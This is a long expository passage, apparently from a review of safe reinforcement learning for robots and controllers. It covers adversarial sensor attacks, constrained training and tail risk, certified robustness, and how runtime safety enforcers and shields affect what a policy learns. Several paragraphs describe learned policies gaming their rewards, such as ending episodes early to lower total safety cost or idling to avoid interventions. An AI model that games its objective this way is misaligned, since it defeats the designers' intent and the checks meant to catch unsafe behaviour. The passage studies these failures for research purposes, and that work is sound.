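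Nobody can work out the worst error by hand for a neural network with 32 sensors. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the safety cost that will follow from a given action. A program calculates how a slight change in each reading would affect that estimate. It then shifts the readings in the direction that raises the estimate, trims them to stay within $\epsilon$, and repeats. The policy acts on the disturbed readings, but the simulator continues from the true state. After a batch of episodes, the learner uses the results to update the policy, then the critic. The search is approximate, so it may miss a worse disturbance.

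Choosing $\epsilon$ is hard because disturbances compound over an episode. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), overly strong attacks can make the task unsolvable, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from, and weak attacks produce little robustness. Liu and colleagues start with small disturbances and increase them during training.

### Disturbing the machine instead of its sensors

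A controller can also fail because the machine responds differently from the simulator. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for both problems and describes the "reality gap", the drop in performance when a policy moves from simulation to the real world.

One way to reduce failures is to train the component against an opponent. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained a second policy to push a simulated robot off course, and this opponent gained whatever reward the robot lost. The opponent can also be another agent in the same space. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) used a six-by-six grid in which the opponent learned by the same algorithm as the agent and earned 100 points for each collision. Adding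 guidance to the agent's reward, or making it skip moves that would hit the opponent, reduced collisions.

Another remedy is to vary the simulator by drawing new values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay at the start of each episode, so the policy cannot rely on any single value. Training this way usually optimises average performance over the range, which is a weaker goal than good performance in the worst case. Suppose 1% of simulated floors are icy. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time on dry floors and always fails on ice averages 98%. It scores higher than a policy that succeeds 97% of the time everywhere, although most people would prefer the second policy on ice. *UACER* (2025) combines the two ideas by training a policy against an opponent and then testing it without the opponent over a range of masses and friction coefficients.

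### Putting a limit on safety costs

The rover's designers had to guess how large a penalty for unsafe actions would outweigh the cost of a detour. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids that guess by keeping safety costs separate from the reward. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total safety cost, the goal is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

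The most common way to solve this is to maximise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on safety costs. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is over the limit $d$ and lowers it when the cost is under. Liu and colleagues combine this with adversarial training by requiring the policy to stay within the limit under every disturbance of the permitted size.

Training with a safety constraint often reduces failures a great deal, but not dependably. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained policies with two common algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a constraint, and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. In a task with a simulated car, the constraint reduced the share of episodes over the safety budget from about 20% to between 3% and 4%. In a task with a four-legged robot, the constrained TRPO policy never exceeded the budget, while the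 unconstrained one did so in 99.8% of episodes. The constrained PPO policy still exceeded the budget in 80% of episodes, even though it was trained to a limit of 25 and the test allowed 100. GS and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the gap between the two algorithms may be partly due to chance.

### Why an average limit permits disasters

The constraint applies to the average over all episodes, so a policy can satisfy it even if a few episodes have very high costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The penalty weight $\lambda$ does not rise, because it depends only on the average. Some of their tasks add a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit,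 and episodes last up to 1,000 steps. A policy could exceed the speed limit throughout one 1,000-step episode in 40, stay within it in the others, and still have an average cost of exactly 25.

Tetteh and Fleming therefore measure the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, known as conditional value at risk. They tested five standard constrained algorithms on three navigation tasks in which an agent has to reach goals among hazards. The worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average over all episodes. One algorithm met it, with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, against about 25 for the best policies.

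One response is to limit the worst episodes directly, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint, some of which targeted the tail, in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks. As the constraints tightened, the reward fell towards zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes still averaged more than about 130. But in the two walking and running tasks with the worst tails, several methods, including training with a lower limit, brought the tail within the limit without a collapse in reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because of the tasks. The running policies often produced episodes that were both safe and rewarding, but such episodes were rare in the navigation tasks. If that is right, a stricter constraint helps only where the policy can find enough safe and useful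 behaviour to learn from.

### Attacks on what the policy observes

A policy that reliably stays within its safety limit may exceed it when its sensors are inaccurate. Liu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best permitted policy operates exactly at the limit. A small disturbance can then push it over.

The tests used a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, each robot earned reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurred a safety cost for crossing them or speeding. In the Circle tasks, it earned reward for following a circle that was partly outside the permitted area. One attack chose the disturbances that most increased the predicted safety cost, and another chose those that most increased the predicted reward. The second attack was often at least as dangerous, because the robots could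 earn extra reward in these tasks only by breaking the rules.

For the table below, Liu and colleagues used only the cost attack in adversarial training. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 50 episodes per run, and the arrows point from the results of ordinary constrained training to those of adversarial training.

| Task | Reward, undisturbed | Cost under the cost attack | Cost under the reward attack |
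|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 → 506 | 184.0 → 0.0 | 184.1 → 0.0 |
| Drone, Run | 346 → 263 | 79.0 → 3.0 | 78.8 → 13.5 |
| Ant, Run | 703 → 615 | 65.6 → 2.2 | 120.7 → 5.3 |
| Car, Circle | 447 → 270 | 38.6 → 1.4 | 89.2 → 9.0 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 → 310 | 24.1 → 0.9 | 20.0 → 11.2 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 → 122 | 67.4 → 1.9 | 80.6 → 9.0 |

Without disturbances, the ordinary policies had average costs below 5. Adversarial training made them much safer under attack but reduced their reward in undisturbed conditions by between 10% and 56%. In nearly every task, it gave weaker protection against the reward attack, which was not used in training. Training with random noise helped much less, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. The car trained that way still had a cost of 183.8 in the Run task under the cost attack.

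Testing a controller with random noise can miss failures, as an experiment with a physical robot shows. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot to drive around an indoor track, using a constraint but no adversarial training. The robot never left the track in 20 undisturbed runs or in 5 runs with random disturbances. When they deliberately chose disturbances of the same maximum size, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs.

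### Disturbances outside the training set

The results in the table come from attacks of the same size as those in training. Fan and colleagues tested the policies that Liu and colleagues had released against a new attack, with disturbances two to four times larger than in the original experiment. In the car's Circle task, adversarial training reduced the cost only from 97 to between 65 and 72. In the drone's Run task, the adversarially trained policies did worse than the ordinary one, with costs between 108 and 259 compared with 66.

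Another defence, which adds a penalty during training whenever a slightly disturbed observation would change the policy's action, worked better. The best version reduced the cost from 97 to 0.8 for the car and from 66 to zero for the drone. Liu and colleagues had found this kind of smoothing less effective than adversarial training, so the ranking of the two methods seems to depend on the attack. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy per defence and task, which makes their ranking uncertain too. The smoother policies also performed less well. In the drone task, reward without disturbances fell from 1,137 to 553.

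The pattern of disturbances over time matters as well as their size. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that builds up gradually from step to step. In the Run task, a simulated ball trained against a single-step attack on its safety cost averaged a cost of 4.6 under that attack, but 29.3 under the gradual one. Training designed for gradual attacks lowered the 29.3 to 1.6. In all four of the paper's tasks, the older training was still safer against the single-step attack it was built for. Under the two other single-step attacks tested, the newer training kept the cost at zero in every task.

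Ordinary sensor noise can also undo the benefit of a constraint. In GS and colleagues' car task, the constrained PPO policy exceeded the safety budget in 3.7% of episodes with accurate sensors and in 18.5% with moderate random noise. The unconstrained policy's rate fell from 19.5% to 14.6%, so it was the safer of the two with noisy sensors, although it failed to complete the task in 70% of those episodes. The constrained TRPO policy tolerated some variation in the car's physical properties but became unreliable when its actions took effect late.

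### Proving how much disturbance a policy tolerates

A search for bad disturbances can find failures in a policy but cannot prove that there are none. Certified training aims for a proof that covers every disturbance within a bound.

The simplest proofs rely on smoothness. Suppose that changing the observation by a distance $\epsilon$ changes the policy's action probabilities by at most $K\epsilon$. Liu and colleagues prove that a single disturbed observation then adds at most

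$$2K\epsilon C\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

to the expected discounted cost, where $C$ is the largest possible cost per step and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The bound can be very loose. With $K=1$, $\epsilon=0.05$, $C=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, one bad reading could add almost 10. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) caps $K$ while a policy learns to copy an expert, and derives a limit on the resulting loss of performance. It also notes that a policy with a large $K$ is not necessarily fragile.

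Tighter proofs track a whole range of inputs through the network. Suppose one unit calculates $2x - y$, with $x$ between 1 and 1.1 and $y$ between 0 and 0.1. A method that treats the inputs separately gives an output range of 1.9 to 2.2, even if $y$ always equals $x - 1$ and the true range is only 2.0 to 2.1. Such overestimates grow from layer to layer, so a safe network may fail the test. Certified training adjusts the network to improve the calculated bound, which makes the network both safer and easier to verify.

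Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, apply this to controllers that must bring a system back to rest. They train the controller together with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must be proved to fall from every state in a region. If $g_\theta(x)$ is positive wherever state $x$ violates this condition, the objective is again a min-max problem, $\min_\theta \max_{x} g_\theta(x)$. They replace the inner maximum with a calculated upper bound. Where the bound is too loose, they split that part of the region in two and continue training on the smaller parts.

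Shi and colleagues' hardest system was a simplified drone with eight state variables, including errors in estimating its position and motion. The previous best method took 8.9 hours to verify a controller for it, while theirs took 0.8 hours and proved stability over a region 164 times larger. However, the final proof required checking 2.7 billion pieces of the state space, compared with 12 for the easiest pendulum. The method also requires the equations of motion, and none of the systems had more than eight state variables.

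Cameras produce far larger inputs. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) handles them by splitting a driving policy into two networks, one that estimates the positions of other cars from an image and one that chooses an action from those positions. The certification starts from a known state and calculates every action that a disturbance of a given size might cause. It simulates each action and repeats the process from the resulting states. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it certifies that size and tries a larger one.

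Wu and colleagues tested this in three simulated road scenarios, looking 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead. They trained the policies against changes to each pixel's brightness of up to 1, 2 or 3 parts in 255. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced a meaningful certificate, and adversarial training often reduced the reward. Methods that trained on calculated bounds did better. Training the whole policy this way, with extra training for the position network on its worst-case errors, gave the best balance of reward and certified safety. Each certificate still covers only one starting state and at most 15 steps.

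Training that makes a policy too cautious also lowers its certified performance. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the performance that could be guaranteed under disturbance first rose and then fell as training was made more risk-averse.

### Following the reward as written

Robust training makes a policy better at pursuing its written objective, whether or not that objective is what the designers meant. GS and colleagues' unconstrained TRPO policy for the four-legged robot was trained without safety costs. With no disturbance, it completed its task in 98.5% of episodes and exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. Training it to withstand shoves and sensor noise would presumably have made it exceed the budget more consistently. GS and colleagues designed their tests partly for this problem, since a company that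 buys a policy may not know what reward the vendor used.

Adding a safety cost helps only with the harms it counts. In a driving task that Fan and colleagues used, the cost counts steps above a speed limit. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no cost. An episode's total cost can also fall as behaviour gets worse. In the drone's Circle task, stronger attacks raised the average cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The episodes became so short that the total cost fell at the largest disturbances. A policy trained to keep that total low could lower it by ending episodes early, unless stopping lost it too much reward.

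## What the component should learn when the enforcer steps in

Developers often keep the enforcer running while the component trains, so that trial and error does no damage. Each intervention involves two actions, the one the component proposed and the one the system executed. Learning algorithms work from records of actions and their results, so developers have to decide which action to record and whether to add a penalty. These choices affect how much the trained component relies on the enforcer, and sometimes whether it learns the task at all.

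### Four ways to record an intervention

An ordinary record holds an observation $o$, an action, a reward $r$ and the next observation $o'$. Suppose the rover of Phan and colleagues is 45 cm from an obstacle at full speed, and the monitor rejects a proposal to hold speed. One step of braking leaves the rover 38 cm from the obstacle. With the target three metres away, that step deducts 61 points. The table shows four records the learner could store, where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed action, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the executed one, $p$ is a penalty of −20,000 points, and hats mark simulated values.

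| Method | Stored data | The rover's record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, no penalty | $(o, u_{\text{des}}, r, o')$ | Hold speed: −61 points, 38 cm left |
| Proposed action with a penalty | $(o, u_{\text{des}}, r+p, o')$ | Hold speed: −20,061 points, 38 cm left |
| Corrected action | $(o, u_{\text{act}}, r, o')$ | Brake hard: −61 points, 38 cm left |
| Simulated outcome of the proposal | $(o, u_{\text{des}}, \hat r, \hat o')$ | Hold speed: −20,000 points, 37 cm left |

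Recording the proposal without a penalty is accurate for the rover and enforcer together, because the rover does slow down when the network proposes to hold speed. But without a penalty, the network isn't trained to brake on its own and may come to depend on the enforcer. Recording the corrected action describes the rover's physics correctly but gives the network no information about the proposal that caused the intervention. Simulating the proposal's outcome lets the network learn what its action would have done, without the risk of trying it. This requires a model of the system, which an enforcer that simulates one step ahead already has.

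Developers can also combine these methods by storing both the penalised proposal and the corrected action, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes. The paper's survey shows little agreement on which method to use. Of 13 general-purpose designs that change unsafe actions and follow one of the first three rows of the table, six penalise the proposal, five record it without a penalty, and two record the corrected action.

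### Training 880 agents and switching the enforcer off

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues compared all of these methods except simulation. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, enforcer and training method. The ten agents for each combination differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the chance events during training. Half of the combinations used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and half used SAC, an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions. Some agents trained without an enforcer for comparison.

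The easiest task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps. The other two tasks simulated docking, one in two dimensions and the other in three. A spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The spacecraft also had a speed limit that fell as it approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. For docking, the enforcer was either a Simplex switch or a barrier filter, and each used either a stored safe region or a simulation of the backup manoeuvre.

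After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times with the enforcer and 100 times without it, to reveal any dependence. These are the docking results for PPO and the Simplex switch that used simulation:

| Task | Training method | Success with enforcer | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | No enforcer, penalty for breaking limits | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 2D | Proposed action, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 |
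| 2D | Proposed action with a penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2D | Corrected action | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3D | No enforcer, penalty for breaking limits | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 3D | Proposed action, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D | Proposed action with a penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 3D | Corrected action | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In two dimensions, the agents trained without a penalty docked reliably only while the enforcer was running. Without it, they broke a limit on 148 of the 176 steps in an average run. The penalty kept agents from depending on the enforcer in three dimensions but not in two.

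The small size of the penalty may explain the failure in two dimensions. Penalised agents lost 0.001 points per intervention, or about 0.11 points over the 108 interventions in an average run. Docking earned 1 point, and approaching the target earned roughly another 1 to 1.6. Agents trained with penalties also lost at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit, but an enforcer that holds the spacecraft to the limit prevents that penalty, leaving only the smaller one for interventions. Hamilton and colleagues did not test other penalty sizes.

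Success rates alone may not show how much an agent depends on the enforcer. With the Simplex switch that used a stored region, unpenalised agents in the 2D task succeeded in 85% of runs with the enforcer and 83% without it, but without it they broke a limit on about 155 of 230 steps. When the enforcer was removed from penalised agents trained with a barrier filter and a stored region, their docking rate fell from 93% to 80%, and they broke a limit on 153 of 391 steps.

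The enforcers were not always effective either. The unpenalised agents with the stored-region switch averaged −22.5 points even with the enforcer on. Their 242 interventions account for only about a quarter of a point, so most of the loss must have come from speeding that the enforcer did not prevent. In the 3D task, the barrier filter that used simulation intervened too often, on almost every step. Agents trained without an enforcer docked in 80% of runs on their own but in only 3% with this filter on.

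### How much depended on the random seed

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that whether an agent becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance. They cite the large standard deviations in groups that became dependent, such as 0.47 for the success rate of 0.34. This is weak evidence, because any yes-or-no outcome with a success rate of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47, whether or not the seeds differ.

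Their comparison agents give a better idea of how much success rates vary by chance. The results include four groups of ten agents trained on 2D docking with a penalty for breaking limits and no enforcer. The enforcers should have affected only the tests, so the four groups should have had similar success rates when tested without one. The rates were 68%, 69%, 76% and 93%. A gap of 20 percentage points between two training methods could therefore be due to chance. The drop from 0.92 to 0.34 is more convincing because it is much larger and because it compares the same agents with and without the enforcer.

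The study also reports that dependence on the enforcer was less common with SAC than with PPO. But the SAC agents rarely docked under any training method, perhaps because the reward had been designed for PPO. The comparison therefore rests mainly on the pendulum task, which was so easy that most SAC and PPO agents scored over 980 out of 1,000 with or without the enforcer. SAC agents also became less safe in some docking tests when the enforcer was removed. Those trained with a penalty and the simulation-based switch had 43 interventions per run with the switch, but spent 341 steps over a limit without it.

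Penalising violations while training without an enforcer was the most reliable method overall. If training has to be safe throughout, as it does on expensive hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising interventions. They also found that Simplex switches worked better for training than barrier filters, probably because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the learner explore more.

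### Why learning from corrected actions can fail

Recording the corrected action usually failed with PPO, though it seems sensible because the system actually took that action. In the pendulum task, agents trained this way averaged 851 points with the enforcer. Without it, they averaged 307, and the pendulum went out of bounds after about 65 of the 200 steps. In the docking task, they almost never succeeded, even with the enforcer.

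The size of the corrections suggests that the problem arose because the network's proposals drifted far outside the usable range. In 2D docking with the stored-region switch, the enforcer changed the proposed action by an average of 12.8, although each thruster could deliver only between −1 and 1. The average change was 0.9 for the unpenalised agents. The proposals apparently drifted because the training data contained no information about what was wrong with them.

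On-policy learning adds another problem. Suppose a simplified rover's policy draws its acceleration from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second squared. The algorithm moves the centre towards the recorded action if the result was better than expected and away from it if the result was worse, with a push proportional to the action's distance from the centre. A typical action of the policy's own is 0.2 away, but the backup's hard braking is 1.6 away, so the push from braking is eight times as strong. If the result was slightly worse than expected, the update moves the policy away from braking. PPO limits the size of its updates but does not correct their direction.

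Phan and colleagues had found a similar failure in a different pendulum task, where a moving cart keeps the pendulum upright. They trained policies for a million steps with TRPO, which is on-policy, and DDPG, which is off-policy. When a policy proposed an unrecoverable action, one training method executed the backup controller's action and recorded that action instead of the proposed one. The other recorded the proposed action with a reward of zero and ended the run. Each acceptable step earned up to 10 points, so a policy could lose thousands of points if a 500-step run ended early.

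They then ran each policy alone from 1,000 starting points and stopped a run as soon as the policy proposed an unrecoverable action. Policies trained on the backup's actions proposed one in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Policies trained on their own penalised proposals never did, with either algorithm, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Policies trained on random recoverable actions instead of the backup's also failed in every run.

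The on-policy problem matters less for DDPG. Phan and colleagues also point out that without penalties, every reward in the training data was positive, so the learner could not estimate how bad an unsafe action would be. The successful method both recorded the proposed action and ended the run, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

Off-policy algorithms can fail when trained on corrected actions, as DDPG did in this test, but they do not always fail. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, SAC agents trained on corrected actions scored about 985 both with and without the enforcer. The tasks, algorithms and enforcers all differed between the two tests, so the comparison does not show why DDPG failed and SAC succeeded.

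The type of correction also seems to matter. Krasowski and colleagues trained controllers for a pendulum and a simplified drone, using four algorithms (PPO in two versions) and ten seeds. Recording corrected actions helped when the enforcer chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it substituted a random safe one, especially with PPO. A random substitute is usually further from the proposal, so the policy is less likely to have chosen it. With both types of correction, penalising the proposal led to the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which on average exceeded the reward from training without an enforcer. These results were measured with the enforcer on, so they do not directly show how much the controllers depend on it.

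Corrected actions cause fewer problems in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy a fixed set of examples. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) moves the policy's outputs towards the nearest actions that satisfy the constraints. The corrected action is then an explicit target, so the learner does not have to infer from rewards whether it was good. The paper also notes that a safety filter's guarantee covers only the filtered actions, so a policy trained behind the filter does not have that guarantee on its own.

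### Retraining while the backup is in control

Phan and colleagues use simulated outcomes in their Neural Simplex Architecture, which continues to train the network after deployment. In the original Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Neural Simplex retrains the network while the backup controller is in charge, then returns control to the network.

When the monitor rejects a proposal, the backup takes over and the system stores the rejected proposal with its penalty. From then on, the network runs in "shadow mode". At each step it receives the real observation and proposes an action, but the system does not execute it. A program simulates the action for one step, calculates the reward and stores the result. The learning algorithm then updates the network.

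Phan and colleagues keep the backup's actions out of the training data because a network trained to imitate the backup might become as slow and cautious as the backup is. The method needs an off-policy algorithm, since the samples do not form a continuous run under the network's control. Hamilton and colleagues describe a version that does store the backup's actions, alongside the simulated outcomes.

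Three choices improved the results. The system kept the data from the original training and replaced it gradually, which made learning more stable. It added random noise to the stored proposals so that they covered more possibilities, but never to the commands that controlled the rover. It also collected samples while the network was in control, but updated the network only while the backup was in control.

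Retraining with the backup in place can work quickly. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained a pendulum controller, which on its own proposed an unrecoverable action in 976 of 1,000 runs. They then ran it 2,000 times with the backup and retraining, and the backup had to take over in only 28 runs. At the original failure rate, nearly every early run would have needed a takeover, so most of the improvement must have come within the first few dozen runs. After 4,477 updates, the controller alone proposed no unrecoverable actions in 1,000 runs.

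The rover took longer to improve. The table compares retraining with continuing the original training, and each column uses the same 1,000 starting points.

| | Before | Retraining, 20,000 updates | Retraining, 50,000 | Retraining, 71,000 | Original training, 71,000 more | Original training, 3 million more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable proposal | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 | 108 | 78 |
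| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 | 668 | 879 |

Retraining did better with about 71,000 updates than the original method did with 3 million. Phan and colleagues attribute this to retraining's focus on states near the edge of the recoverable region, where the network makes its mistakes. However, the system collected samples throughout 10,000 runs of around 140 steps each, or about 1.4 million steps, so retraining's advantage in data is much smaller than its advantage in updates. The figures also come from a single retraining experiment in the same obstacle field that the network had trained in.

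### Handing control back

The rover's backup returns control at 81 cm, which is the monitor's full-speed threshold of 41 cm plus the 40 cm the rover can cover in five steps. Even a network that drives straight at the obstacle therefore keeps control for five steps.

This rule checks only the rover's position, so the network may regain control before it has corrected its mistake. For the pendulum, Phan and colleagues used a stricter test, which requires more computation. It simulates the current network for ten steps and returns control only if the pendulum stays safe throughout. Neither rule affects safety, because the monitor keeps checking every proposal after the handover. Changing the number of steps in either rule, five for the rover and ten for the pendulum, made little difference to how long the backup stayed in control.

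### An artificial pancreas and a discrepancy

Phan and colleagues also tested retraining on a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes between meals. The controller should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. It cannot remove delivered insulin, so the backup's safest action is to turn the pump off. To check a dose, the monitor simulates the patient with the pump off after that dose until glucose starts to rise again, and accepts the dose only if the lowest level is safe.

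The controller, again deliberately undertrained, proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining it did so in none, and its average reward nearly tripled. It is unclear how many updates this took. The results table lists only 61, but according to the text, 250 of the first 400 runs led to a takeover and retraining, with no takeovers in later runs. The method updates the network at every step while the backup is in control, so 250 takeovers should mean at least 250 updates. In the pendulum test, each takeover led to about 160 updates. Either one of the figures is wrong or the procedure was different for this test, so the result supports the claim that retraining worked but not that it needed only 61 updates.

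Using the method with real patients would raise another problem. Phan and colleagues suggest that a controller might perform badly because it was trained with the wrong physiological values for the patient. If the monitor and the retraining simulation used the same wrong values, the monitor could allow dangerous doses and retraining would reinforce the mistake.

### When a policy keeps pushing against its shield

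A policy that does not learn from interventions may also perform badly with the enforcer on. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, studied a simulated robot that has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas, using only camera images. The shield learns a model of the world from experience and uses it at each step to simulate 512 possible futures, up to 30 steps ahead. If at least 99% of them are safe, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise, a separate policy trained only to avoid hazards chooses the action.

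When the main policy received no safety information, results varied widely. Goodall and Belardinelli hypothesise that the main policy was "fighting" the shield for control. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a hazard, the main policy drives towards the hazard and the backup brakes. The main policy then proposes the same route again, and the robot may make no progress. This hypothesis fits the way the main policy trains. It learns from futures simulated from its own actions, without the shield, so the route through the hazard may still look best in those simulations.

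Their simplest remedy was to penalise predicted safety costs. In ordinary training, an action's influence on the policy depends on the total reward $G$ that follows it. They replaced this with

$$G - \alpha G^C,$$

where $G^C$ is the total safety cost that follows and $\alpha$ sets its weight. This penalises predicted harm rather than interventions, so the main policy learns to avoid the hazard even though its practice runs do not include the shield.

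They also tried two more elaborate versions that reduce the credit for rewards earned unsafely. Suppose a simulated run through a hazard earns 5 points and has a safety cost of 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the simple penalty leaves a total of 2, which still encourages the route. If the reward is reduced to zero, the total is −3, which discourages the route.

On the easiest task, all three versions performed similarly after a million frames. They earned between 17.3 and 18.2 points per episode and had between 9,400 and 13,900 safety violations in total during training. A constrained method without a shield earned 19.2 points but had about 25,000 violations. After ten million frames, the version with the simple penalty had become less stable and earned 16.6 points, while the two more elaborate versions earned 18.7 and 19.5. The three uncertainty ranges overlap, and Goodall and Belardinelli call for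 more work on whether these methods converge reliably. With thousands of violations during training, a shield that uses a learned model and a learned backup is also far from guaranteeing safety.

### Choosing a penalty and testing for dependence

If the component may have to operate without its enforcer, these results support recording the component's own proposal with a penalty. How to set the penalty is less clear. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), developers have used constant penalties, penalties proportional to the size of the correction, and penalties designed for a specific filter.

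*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the reward by the distance between the proposed and executed actions. It also stores the proposed action for training the policy and the executed action for training the world model, because the executed action caused the next state.

A proportional penalty suits an enforcer that makes the smallest possible change. In the rover example, with an obstacle 45 cm ahead, the monitor would accept any braking of at least 0.76 metres per second squared. If the network proposed 0.70, a filter that chose the nearest acceptable action would change it by only 0.06, so the penalty would be small. A Simplex switch would apply the full 1.6, a change of 0.90, so a proportional penalty would heavily punish a nearly acceptable proposal and push the network towards imitating its backup. A constant penalty avoids this but does not distinguish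 small mistakes from large ones.

Any penalty also has to be large enough, relative to the task reward, to affect what the component learns. The 0.001-point penalty in Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks may have been too small. A very large penalty could teach the component to avoid interventions by doing nothing useful, a form of the reward hacking that Krasowski and colleagues warn about. Intervention counts would not reveal this. In 3D docking with the stored-region switch, penalised SAC agents averaged 1.7 interventions per run but docked in 0.5% of runs. The penalty may not have been the cause, because unpenalised SAC agents rarely docked either.

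Some developers leave out the penalty deliberately. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through its safety filter with no safety term in the reward, so that the policy adapts to the interventions. It then deploys the two together. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such filtering need not reduce the performance a policy eventually reaches. In these designs, the policy can depend on the filter as long as the filter is always present and working.

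Developers can check whether a component depends on the enforcer without exposing a real machine to danger. Phan and colleagues' tests ended each run at the first proposal the monitor rejected, and developers can do the same on hardware if the backup takes over at that point. The share of runs with no rejected proposals then estimates how often the component could have completed a run alone. The estimate depends on the monitor being accurate, and an overcautious monitor will make the component look worse than it is.

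Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks with few variables and accurate sensors. Hamilton and colleagues leave sensor noise, disturbances and transfer to real robots to future work. They also had not yet compared simulated outcomes with the other ways of recording an intervention. None of these experiments combined penalties for interventions with adversarial training, so it is unknown whether a component that has learned to manage without its enforcer would still manage when its sensors are wrong.

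## Training with an enforcer that will stay in place

A component that will always run behind its enforcer does not need to behave correctly without it. Its developers can therefore leave out the penalty for interventions and treat the enforcer as a fixed part of the environment.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that filtering need not limit how well the component can eventually perform, but their proof applies only if the enforcer meets a strict definition.

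### What counts as a perfect filter

Let $\Omega^*$ be the safe region. In a state $s$ inside it, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in $\Omega^*$. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of such actions. A filter $\phi$ takes the state and the proposed action $a$ and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if, in every state in $\Omega^*$,

- $\phi(s,a)$ is in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, whatever $a$ is, and
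- $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

So a perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. The definition does not specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one, so a filter that responds to unsafe actions by braking as hard as possible can qualify. The rover's monitor fails the second condition even with flawless sensors, because its recoverable region is smaller than the safe region.

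The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the safe region, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the reward and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the safe region during training, whatever the learner proposes. A learning algorithm that converges for ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter present. If a policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together score within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

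### Why the filter removes nothing useful

The proof compares two equations for $V(s)$, the highest expected total reward from state $s$. A learner restricted to safe actions has

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a] \big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A learner behind the filter may propose any action in the full set $A$, but the system executes $\phi(s,a)$:

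$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)] \big\}.$$

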